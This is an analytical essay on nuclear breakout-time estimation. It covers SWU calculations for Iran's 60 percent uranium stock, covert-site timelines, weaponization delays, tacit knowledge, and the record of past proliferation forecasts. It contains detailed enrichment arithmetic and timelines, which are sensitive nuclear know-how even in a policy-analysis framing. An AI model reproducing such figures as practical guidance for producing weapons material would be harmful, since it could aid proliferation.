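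If the plant starts with uranium at 60 percent and leaves tails of 20 percent, one kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed, and the work is 1.76 + 0.62 − 0.14, or about 2.2 SWU. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the second plant needs less work by leaving a lot of uranium-235 in its tails. The table removes that advantage by assuming tails of 0.3 percent throughout.

| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
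|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU | None |
| 5% | 19 kg | 56 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Even on this stricter comparison, nearly all the work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent, because the amount of material left to process shrinks along the way. A plant that starts with natural uranium has to process 218 kilograms to remove the unwanted isotope, but at 60 percent only a kilogram and a half is left. Rubio's remark that Iran was nine tenths of the way there was, if anything, an understatement. The 5 percent row is a bigger problem for the treaty, because a state that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done about 70 percent of the work for whatever quantity it holds.

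### From work to time

The last step is to divide the enrichment work required, in SWU, by the centrifuges' output in SWU per year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did this for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). Making a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was then running about 9,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, each producing at most 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives a little over half a year, and Heinonen's estimate was six to seven months. Iran also had tons of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, and using that as feed cut the estimate to three months with the same centrifuges.

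By May 2025 Iran had better machines and much richer feed. Lincy and Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control estimated that the two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, could do about 130 SWU a day in total. They assumed that each weapon needs 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, which takes about 34 kilograms of Iran's 60 percent material and 96 SWU to produce. At that rate, Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in less than a day and for five in just under four days, which they rounded up to about a week.

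In 2020, the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* concluded that Iran could not dash to five weapons in any practical length of time, and that even a dash to one would be too risky. By 2025, almost every input to the calculation except the target had changed.

Official estimates were similar by then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week to make enough material for one weapon. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* had put the time at zero once Iran held 43.1 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, slightly more than a significant quantity. Zero makes sense if uranium at 60 percent already counts as weapons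 material, which is defensible because Lincy and Milhollin say Iran could have used it directly, though in weapons that would be harder to deliver. The gap between zero and a week therefore reflects a disagreement about how enriched uranium must be to count as weapons material.

### Why 441 kilograms is called ten weapons' worth

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew quickly just before the war. Fortune (2025) reported that the IAEA put it at 408.6 kilograms on May 17, 2025, almost 50 percent more than in February. The agency estimated that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by mid-June, when the bombing began. It based that estimate on information from Iran, its own checks up to June 12, and the plants' past operation (TribToday, 2025).

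The agency still used the same number in November 2026. It is supposed to check such material every month, but according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it had been unable to verify the stock since the June 2025 bombing. The figure therefore describes what Iran had 17 months earlier. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb.

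Each significant quantity contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes about 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium (25 divided by 0.6). The stock of 440.9 kilograms is about ten and a half times that, hence the figure of ten weapons. This assumes that the plant recovers practically all the uranium-235. If the tails were 20 percent, as in the worked example, each weapon would need about 49 kilograms of feed, and the stock would be enough for nine.

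The amount of material per weapon makes a bigger difference. Iran Watch assumes that each weapon requires 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium in gas form, of which 16 end up in the finished weapon. To be cautious, it also treats "up to 60 percent" as 54 percent. On those assumptions, each weapon takes 33.4 kilograms of the stock, which is enough for 13 weapons. If Cochran and Paine's seven kilograms were enough for the finished weapon, with the same proportion lost in processing, the stock would make about 30. Estimates for the same uranium therefore range from ten weapons to about 30.

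Some differences between published counts seem to come from outdated figures or imprecise wording. Lincy and Milhollin wrote that 408.6 kilograms would fuel up to eight weapons, but at their own figure of 33.6 kilograms per weapon it would fuel 12, the number Iran Watch gave in its next version. Eight fits the smaller stock of February 2025, so they may not have updated the number. The Congressional Research Service describes the 440.9 kilograms as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, but the IAEA weighs only the uranium in the gas. Uranium makes up about two thirds of the gas by weight, so anyone who took the Service's wording literally would get seven weapons instead of ten.

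Some counts also include the less enriched uranium. Iran Watch reached "more than two dozen" weapons for the stock of May 2025 by adding two from the 20 percent material and 13 from the 5 percent material. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gives eight to nine weapon cores within a few months, but 20 to 22 warheads if Iran could use its full capabilities without interference. The extra weapons are a much less urgent concern than the higher totals suggest, because the 5 percent material still needs over ten times as much enrichment work per weapon as the 60 percent material.

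### Machine performance and set-up time

A centrifuge's enrichment rate is harder to establish than the size of a stockpile. Davenport notes that IAEA reports have documented the IR-1 for more than a decade, and that the United States reportedly ran a set of IR-1s to check its assumptions. The newer models have no such public record. Iran says its IR-6 produces about 10 SWU a year. Iran Watch uses 6.6, which it calculated from how much uranium two groups of IR-6s had to supply to other machines at Fordow in 2022.

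Breakout estimates can depend heavily on the assumed output of each centrifuge. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, considers a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, an intermediate model. The plant would take 4.5 months to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from 3.5 percent feed if each machine produced 3 SWU a year, and 2.2 months if each produced 5. Both outputs seemed possible in 2013, when the institute first studied the case, but later IAEA data suggested about 3.6 SWU.

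Albright and Burkhard also object to the simple division. The textbook formula describes an ideal cascade, a set of linked centrifuges that wastes no separative work, and they say Iran's cascades were far from ideal. They therefore lengthen the estimated breakout time with corrections from computer simulations and from data on how Iran's centrifuges ran. For February 2020, they estimated 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Much of that range came from uncertainty about whether most of Iran's low-enriched uranium was enriched to nearer 3.5 or 4.5 percent.

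Analysts also have to decide which centrifuges to count. When the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, the US government put Iran's breakout time at 12 months. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives 12.4 months, assuming Iran would reinstall only its old IR-1s. If Iran also reinstalled the 1,000 IR-2m machines it had in storage, which they assume would take three months, the breakout time drops to seven or eight months. They think Iran would have reinstalled the IR-2ms early because they were among its best machines. That seems right, and it means the official figure depended on Iran leaving some of its best centrifuges in storage while it raced to build a bomb.

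Breakout time also depends on how many weapons a state wants. Davenport thinks Iran is highly unlikely to leave the treaty for a single untested bomb, which would be a poor deterrent. Planning for several would take longer and raise the chance of detection. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges starting from natural uranium would need four months for one weapon and 20 months for five. At Iran's known plants in 2025, however, the difference between one weapon and five was only a few days. Davenport's point was sound in 2020, but it became much weaker once Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

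### Open dash against sneak-out

All the official figures above assume an open dash, in which a state uses the plants and material that inspectors already know about. In a sneak-out, the state reaches a weapon through secret facilities. Heinonen adds "creep-out", in which a state slowly increases its permitted stocks and tests how much others will tolerate.

A state making an open dash would risk detection before it succeeded and would invite an attack on the plants it was using. Lincy and Milhollin say that no country has ever tried one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government judged that Iran was more likely to use covert plants, yet its one-year estimate, the best-known number in the debate, left them out.

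After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch estimated the minimum time Iran would need to make material for five weapons at secret sites of various sizes. Five is the number Iran planned to build in its earlier weapons program. Iran Watch assumed the sites would contain a mixture of Iran's three main types of advanced centrifuge.

| Secret site | From 60% uranium | From 5% uranium | From natural uranium |
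|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 centrifuges | 15 days | 153 days | 496 days |
| 1,566 centrifuges | 29 days | 305 days | 992 days |
| 1,044 centrifuges | 45 days | 473 days | 1,535 days |
| Two sites with 1,044 each | 23 days | 237 days | 768 days |

The largest site could do about 39 SWU a day. Material for five weapons takes 560 SWU from the 60 percent stock or 19,464 SWU from natural uranium, and dividing each by 39 gives the times in the first row. Starting with 60 percent uranium instead of natural uranium makes enrichment about 33 times faster, while tripling the number of centrifuges makes it only three times faster. Losing half the 60 percent stock would not change the first column, because five weapons need only 167 kilograms.

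Changing the amount of material per weapon changes every entry in proportion. The 496 days become about 690 with the IAEA's significant quantity, and about 217 with Cochran and Paine's seven kilograms and Iran Watch's allowance for losses. Analysts who agree about the site, the machines and the feed can therefore reach estimates ranging from seven months to nearly two years because they disagree about this one input.

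The table leaves out the time needed to build a site and install the centrifuges, which matters most for the shortest published times. Adding the three months that Albright and Burkhard allow for reinstalling 1,000 stored machines would increase the 15 days to about 15 weeks, but would lengthen the 496 days by less than a fifth. The 15 days is therefore Iran's breakout time only if a secret plant is already finished.

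Iran may have enough centrifuges for an enrichment site. Just before the strikes, it had nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed but not running, and Iran Watch thinks some may have survived. The IAEA has also been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed over those years, it would have more than 1,300 spare. A site with about 3,000 centrifuges would cover about as much area as two hockey rinks.

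Outsiders may know little even about a site that a state has declared, such as the plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the IAEA did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was inside a tunnel complex where, according to Grossi, Iran also kept a significant amount of its most highly enriched uranium. An analyst therefore cannot supply the stock or the rate of work for this plant.

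US and IAEA officials have said they were confident of detecting a covert Iranian attempt. Iran Watch adds that Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program thoroughly enough to make any secret work risky. Heinonen is less confident, pointing out that the Soviet centrifuge program went undetected for years and that Syria's reactor and North Korea's enrichment plant came as surprises.

Calculating the open dash is still useful because a secret plant is quick only if it starts with enriched uranium, and the enriched uranium that outsiders know of came from declared plants. As long as inspectors check that stock regularly, a state can't move much of it to a secret site unnoticed. To avoid detection, it would have to start with natural uranium, which would take a year or more. Safeguards on the known stock therefore slow both routes. In Iran, that protection ended when the inspections stopped.

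The two routes also overlap. Albright's *Going for the Bomb*, written while inspectors still had access, describes how Iran could have kept them out of a declared plant on some pretext and enriched uranium there before they returned. Iran could also have prepared the rest of a weapon in secret and diverted the uranium only near the end, which might have left other governments less than two months to respond. A breakout estimate would then be accurate about the length of the last stage but misleading about how long the whole project had been under way.

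### A minimum is not a forecast

Lincy and Milhollin call their result a "minimum theoretical time". They assume that every available centrifuge runs continuously at its proved or estimated rate, and they expect the real time to be longer. Such a minimum is useful for deciding how often inspectors should visit, because they need to arrive before the fastest plausible attempt could succeed, but it is a poor guide to when a state will actually have the material.

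Albright and Burkhard aim for something between the two, which they call a "credible worst-case estimate". It allows for broken centrifuges and known inefficiencies but not for all the problems and delays that have troubled Iran's program. They give no best estimate because the program was changing too fast and was too secretive for anyone to attach probabilities to the outcomes. This is a fair way to handle the uncertainty as long as readers don't mistake the worst case for the expected date, which would usually lead them to expect the bomb too soon. Estimates of how little extra work would bring out a dangerous capability in an AI model can mislead in the same way.

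This confusion appeared in March 2026, when President Trump said that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) suggests that the figure may have come from the time a fully working Iranian complex would have needed to enrich the 60 percent stock to weapons grade, which was a matter of weeks. But the complex was far from fully working after the bombing of June 2025, and US and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The stock might have been intact, but with no known centrifuges running, the old breakout time no longer applied. Even a correct figure would have covered only the time needed to produce the material, not the time needed to build a weapon from it.

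### Why analysts settled on fissile material

Levite and Dalton think a threshold state needs more than fissile material. Fissile material became the standard measure partly because producing it is the most difficult step in making nuclear weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*.

Albright and Burkhard give a more practical reason. Once a state has enough weapons-grade uranium, it can do the remaining work at small hidden sites, and outsiders might see nothing more until it tests a device. Enrichment is the last stage at which outsiders have a good chance of noticing and intervening. This justifies watching the material closely, but it also means breakout time only measures progress up to the point where outsiders lose sight of the program.

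Breakout time also had political uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, it served in the negotiations over the 2015 deal as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's weapons capability that officials could discuss in public. The April 2026 version of the service's report quotes an email from a State Department official, who said the timeline had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". That version also says that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's capability. The October version says more mildly that the one-year estimate "did not completely measure" it.

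Breakout time measures only capacity, and it shortened appropriately as Iran added centrifuges and enriched its stock further. Between May 2019 and June 2020, as Iran breached the limits of the deal, estimates of its breakout time fell from about 12 months to between three and six. Yet the State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not engaged in the key work of designing or developing a weapon, and Davenport saw no sign that its leaders had moved closer to deciding to build one.

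## The steps after the material, and how past estimates fared

Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and two American estimates for Iran in 2026 show how much longer it can take to build the bomb. In February, the White House envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was about a week from having enough enriched uranium for at least one bomb, according to The Washington Times (2026). In May, Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about nine months to a year to build one. The two estimates differ in their endpoints and in their assumptions about what survived the bombing of June 2025.

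### A week or a year

An older estimate in the Reuters report lets us separate the two causes. Before the bombing, the agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a bomb, though enrichment alone would have taken about a week. Moving the endpoint from the material to the bomb added roughly three to six months. After the bombing, the agencies raised their estimate to between nine months and a year, an increase of six months. On these figures, the change of endpoint accounts for between a third and a half of the gap, and the damage accounts for the rest.

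This calculation assumes that Witkoff's estimate of one week described Iran as it was before the bombing. That estimate matches the official ones from early 2025 but not conditions in February 2026, when Iran had no known enrichment plant running. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that if Iran could still reach its whole stock of 60 percent enriched uranium and had thousands of centrifuges in storage, it would need about six weeks to install enough of them, then five to ten days to enrich the uranium for one weapon. CSIS puts the total at one to three months. Witkoff's figure is about right for the enrichment itself but leaves out the time Iran would first need to set up a new plant.

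CSIS also considers the possibility that the bombing destroyed or buried the more highly enriched uranium, as Israeli officials believed. Iran would then have to start from uranium enriched to 2 to 5 percent, and CSIS estimates that breakout would take at least six to twelve months. That estimate looks short, because the steps CSIS lists would take about nine to 17 months unless they overlap. CSIS allows six months to a year to rebuild enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the machines, and one to two months to enrich the uranium.

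The war that began on February 28, 2026 did not change the intelligence estimate. Reuters' sources attributed this partly to the targets, which were mostly conventional military ones, although Israel also hit several important nuclear sites. The estimate gives the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it started, so it could stay at nine months to a year from the summer of 2025 until May 2026 without being wrong. A reader who mistook it for a forecast would have expected an Iranian bomb by the summer of 2026.

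Officials disagreed even more widely about the damage. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which the agency held with low confidence, said the bombing had set Iran back only months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, a Pentagon spokesman later cited a setback of one to two years, and Gabbard said Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main sites. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years". The association complains that it was unclear what American officials were measuring. Iran could return to the threshold without rebuilding all three sites, so Gabbard's estimate of the time to rebuild and the leaked estimate of the delay to a bomb could both be right. In the association's worst case, Iran had already moved uranium and advanced centrifuges to a small secret site, and its breakout time was only weeks.

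The word "bomb" causes a similar problem because it can mean a crude device or a missile warhead. The Arms Control Association thinks that Iran, once it had weapons-grade uranium, would probably need months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a warhead for a ballistic missile. CSIS reports that before the strikes US intelligence allowed at least three months for assembling a deliverable weapon, whereas Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS attributes this difference to the type of weapon each estimate describes, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the uranium alone took one to two weeks, as US analysts thought, Mossad's figure left about a week at most for everything else, while the Arms Control Association allows months for the same crude device. Mossad must have assumed that Iran had already done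 most of the other work or could do it in parallel. US officials maintained that Iran had not resumed weapons work since 2003.

Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that the US believed the new supreme leader wanted a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. If so, an estimate of nine months to a year may be too short for such a weapon.

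### Why the later steps are hard to time

Weaponization has no equivalent of the separative work unit, and outsiders see much less of it than of enrichment, but some steps have published time estimates. The IAEA estimates that converting weapons-grade uranium to metal may take one to three weeks in a working facility. In June 2025 Rubio argued that Iran could no longer build a bomb because the strikes had destroyed its conversion plant. The Arms Control Association replied that Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory and could restore the capability fairly quickly. Both sides knew roughly how long conversion takes but disagreed about how soon Iran could begin, which depends on people and spare equipment that outsiders cannot count.

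Other causes of delay are even harder to put into a formula. CSIS mentions paranoia, bureaucratic friction, trouble buying parts and the loss of knowledge when scientists die. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 and said the killings had helped set the program back. Iran also has to choose between speed and secrecy, and its leaders might prefer a slower program that is harder to find.

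How much the killings delayed Iran depends on whether the scientists had written down what mattered, so that their colleagues could carry on, or whether their knowledge was mostly skill that their successors would have to learn again. Analysts had argued long before 2025 about whether written knowledge is enough, and the best-known evidence that it is comes from an American experiment in the 1960s.

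### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American centers for designing nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a bomb without using classified information. US officials were worried about which country would get the bomb next after France, the fourth to do so, and called this the "Nth country" problem. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

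David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use anything in the open literature and the laboratory's computers. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. A committee supervised them but communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work. It ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The physicists believed that their design was credible without a real one.

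It is not certain that they were right. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable. But government censors have removed most of the technical evaluation. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) found in what was left that the laboratory's own calculations had differed from the physicists' numbers. Its two reviewers also thought the physicists' confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein has what he calls a hunch that the device would have produced a few kilotons at most.

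Wellerstein wrote before the Archive published a record of the classified briefings that followed the experiment. In that record, Frank says that the experiment succeeded and that its success is not secret. His statement makes success more likely than it looked in 2012, but he worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and nobody outside the government can check the calculations behind his conclusion.

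Even a complete success would have shown less than people often claim. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known when they started. They chose the harder of the two basic designs, partly because it was more interesting, and the reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Most importantly, the three physicists built nothing, whereas the laboratory's cost estimate for making such weapons assumed a production complex with several hundred employees.

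The experiment therefore suggests that a lack of secret design information would delay a state with good physicists by at most a few years. It did not measure how long the same state would need to turn a design into a device. Tests of how far people get on a dangerous task with an AI model's help leave a similar gap if they cover only the planning.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designs and textbooks leave out much of what a weapons program needs. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot. People acquire tacit knowledge by practice or from someone who already has it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives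 the example of Iran's early centrifuges. Iran had plenty of information on how to build the machines, but many of them destroyed themselves because technicians made a small mistake in assembling them. Finding the cause probably took weeks.

Experts on the wartime bomb project badly underestimated the practical work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the 1995 article, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for his laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but most of the surprises were in engineering. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a friend not to join because he thought making the bomb would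 be easy once the material was available.

Later programs were no faster than the American one, which suggests that written knowledge was not enough. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and tried to copy it, but this took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It had planned a staff of fewer than 400 for all its atomic research, but by 1952 it had more than 1,000 working on the weapon alone.

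These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the times include producing the material. The Soviet Union's four years included creating a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so they are not an estimate of weaponization time. Livermore's own early history is a better test, because the laboratory opened in 1952 in a country that already had the material, and its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's records. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it did not have a success until 1955, partly because it had deliberately tried something new. Still, its staff were professionals with far more information than the three physicists in the laboratory's Nth Country Experiment were allowed a decade later.

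Pakistan may be another state that had the material and the instructions but not the skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the program, because Pakistan still had to learn how to build the device.

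There is also good evidence against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. *Knowing Machines* concedes that every country outside the United States seems to have succeeded with its first nuclear test, which would be surprising if the skills were so hard to recreate. North Korea's weak test of 2006 came after the book was published. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, adds that nothing in their research rules out a crude device built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, as South Africa to some extent did. Tacit knowledge is thus a better reason to expect a missile warhead to take a long time than to dismiss short estimates for a crude device.

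Dennis's conclusion that missing skills slow a program but do not stop it fits this record best. He also points out that the skills a task needs can change. A common method of copying DNA once depended on a single gifted technician in each laboratory, and now any trained person can do it with a machine. If weapons work has changed in the same way, estimates based on the history of the 1940s and 1950s will overstate how long a modern program would take.

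### Badly run programs

Management matters as well as skill. Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects states have launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. He blames rulers who interfere with their scientists and so destroy the professional standards that a complex project needs. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable found this convincing but noted that other scholars credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty came into force in 1970, so its effects are hard to separate from those of bad management.

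Iraq is one of Hymans's main cases. In his account, as summarized in a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), the program began to make slow progress in the 1980s, until Saddam Hussein's relative Hussein Kamel took it over in May 1987. Kamel threw its administration into disorder, abruptly changed its enrichment plans, and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign attention. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues more generally that dictators like Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi weaken state institutions to stay in power, and then lack the institutions they need to run a complicated technical program.

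An analyst who counts buildings and budgets will overestimate a badly managed program like Iraq's, but bad management is hard to see from abroad and risky to rely on. The subtitle of *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) suggested that Iran's program might fail on its own too. By 2025 Iran was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent in quantity, so its enrichment program, at least, had not failed. Iran's ability to finish a weapon is still untested, since US intelligence saw no order to build one before the bombing.

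### Forecasts and outcomes

Many estimates cannot be scored because they are conditional. If analysts say a state could build a bomb within a year of deciding to, and the state never decides to build one, the estimate is neither right nor wrong. Forecasts that named a date or described an existing program are easier to check.

War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes early American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman said "never". The table lists these alongside later forecasts for Iraq and Iran.

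| Program | Forecast or belief | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, mid-1940s | 1953, 20 years or never | First test in 1949 | Too slow |
| Iraq, before 1991 | A much smaller enrichment effort than existed | Large hidden program, but no bomb's worth of material | Underestimated the effort |
| Iraq, 2002 | Rebuilding its program, with a weapon probably within the decade | Program had ended in 1991 | Overestimated |
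| Iran, 1992 (Netanyahu) | Able to produce a weapon in three to five years | No weapon by late 2026 | Too fast |
| Iran, 2007 (US agencies) | Able to make enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 | Could have done so within months by 2012 | About right |

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies missed much of Iraq's nuclear program. Dennis thinks they misjudged Iraq's skills. They expected it to start from the point other states had reached, but it was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Inspectors found the full extent of the program only after the war. Even so, Iraq had not made enough material for one bomb or solved all the problems of designing a weapon. Someone who knew about every machine but nothing about Kamel's management might have overestimated what the program had achieved.

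In October 2002 US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could make a weapon within several months to a year if it got fissile material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought there was too little evidence of a revived program. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The earlier surprise probably contributed to this error, since analysts who had once missed a large hidden program were reluctant to take a lack of evidence as a sign that no program existed. Israel may have reacted similarly to a surprise of its own. CSIS reports that Israeli officials grew more worried about Iran after they failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

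Forecasts of an Iranian bomb have repeatedly been too early. Netanyahu said in 1992 that Iran would be able to produce a weapon in three to five years, which was plainly wrong. On June 13, 2025, announcing Israel's first strikes, he said it could take a year or only months, but that forecast cannot be tested because Israel was already bombing the plants. US agencies did better in 2007 with the narrower question of when Iran would be able to produce enough material for a weapon. By 2012 it could have done so within months. This single success is weak evidence that enrichment is easier to forecast than a government's decision to build a weapon.

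Researchers who have counted many such forecasts disagree about whether they more often overestimate or underestimate a country's progress. A political scientist writing in Good Authority, a site for political research, found that since the 1960s US agencies had underestimated progress ten times as often as they overestimated it, with Iraq in 2003 a major exception. By contrast, Alexander Montgomery-Amo of Reed College sees the Iraq error as part of a decades-old pattern of exaggerating nuclear threats, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*. The abstract *Misunderestimation* (2006) reports that the United States overestimated some programs and underestimated others.

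The counts may differ because they include different kinds of prediction. One of the underestimates in *Good Authority* is the CIA's failure to warn that the Soviet Union was sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which is weak evidence of how well analysts can predict the timing of a weapons program. Predictions of how many countries will get the bomb have tended to be too high. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are still only nine. The cases above suggest that analysts tend to underestimate work they cannot see, and to expect a state to finish sooner than it does once they believe it wants a weapon, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

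### Why insiders and outsiders misjudge a program

Levite and Dalton explain why people inside a program are often no better placed than outsiders to say how close it is to a weapon. Scientists know the state of their own work, but in a first program none of them has ever put a whole weapon together, so they may underestimate the remaining difficulties. They may also be unaware of foreign sabotage. Some have reasons to mislead their superiors, to win approval, protect themselves or secure a better position. Iraqi scientists apparently promised Saddam faster progress than was technically possible. A ruler who knows little about the work cannot easily spot such a promise.

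Foreign experts make different mistakes. Most come from established nuclear powers and judge a new program by their own experience, which may be decades old. They may assume that another state would want the same reliability and safety, when it might accept a cruder weapon to get one sooner. Their mistakes about Iraq's calutrons fit this pattern. They may also know about sabotage that the program's scientists have not noticed, and overestimate how much it achieved.

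Good intelligence does not always remove these biases. If a foreign agency had intercepted the Iraqi scientists' promises to Saddam, the document would have been authentic but its timetable wrong. Agreement between an insider's estimate and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence that either is right if one drew on the other.

Levite and Dalton's list can help analysts question an estimate but not correct it, because it includes reasons for error in both directions but not the size of those errors. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in the foreword to their study that the American record on proliferation has in most cases been "reassuringly good". He names Iraq as an intelligence failure and North Korea as a policy failure. His assessment is a fair reminder that the famous mistakes are not a random sample, though he spent his career at one of the agencies he is judging.

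Political leaders add further bias by choosing which estimate to repeat. In February 2026 the Trump administration was still describing the June strikes as a historic success, and the CIA's director had told lawmakers that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. But Witkoff, asking why Iran had not come to the negotiating table, said the country was a week away from having enough material for a bomb.

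## Scoring nuclear capacity across countries

Analysts need detailed knowledge of a state's plants and stockpiles to estimate how soon it could build a bomb. Political scientists who study why nuclear weapons spread want to compare every country over many decades, so they use cruder measures based on public records. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, Meyer (1984) asked whether a country that becomes technically able to make nuclear weapons must eventually do so. He first had to work out which countries were able, and he concluded that political and military factors explained countries' choices.

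### Lists of industries

Meyer checked each country for ten resources, including uranium deposits, metallurgists, nitric acid and electricity. He could not count some of them directly, so he used substitutes, which Sagan (2010) describes in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*. He assumed that a country had enough nuclear engineers if it had operated a research reactor for three years. He assumed that it had enough specialists in explosives and electronics if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled cars and made radios and television sets. By these rules, 34 countries could have built nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll later extended the data and counted 48 for 1992, but he assumed that any country could buy uranium, whereas Meyer had required a country to have its own.

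Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke shortened the list to seven for a 2007 article. Their *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (2006) explains how they scored 192 countries from 1939 to 2002.

| Requirement | What counts as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Known uranium deposits, or uranium already produced |
| Metallurgists | Production of crude steel or aluminum |
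| Chemical engineers | Production of nitric or sulfuric acid |
| Nitric acid | Production of non-organic fertilizer |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of running a reactor |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Making or assembling motor vehicles, and making radios or televisions |
| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity, or equivalent output |

A country gets one point for each requirement it meets, so scores run from zero to seven. Jo and Gartzke left out several of Meyer's indicators because almost any country could meet them. Their scores correlate at 0.987 with an index built from all ten of his indicators, so the shorter list loses very little. But two lists that draw on the same industrial statistics can agree closely even if both are poor measures of which countries could build a bomb.

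Because the index adds up points, a country can also make up for having no uranium by having a car factory, which no actual weapons program could do. Sagan's main complaint is that the index does not treat fissile material as a necessary condition. The nuclear material row doesn't fix this, because a country with uranium in the ground still has to do a great deal of work to produce enriched uranium.

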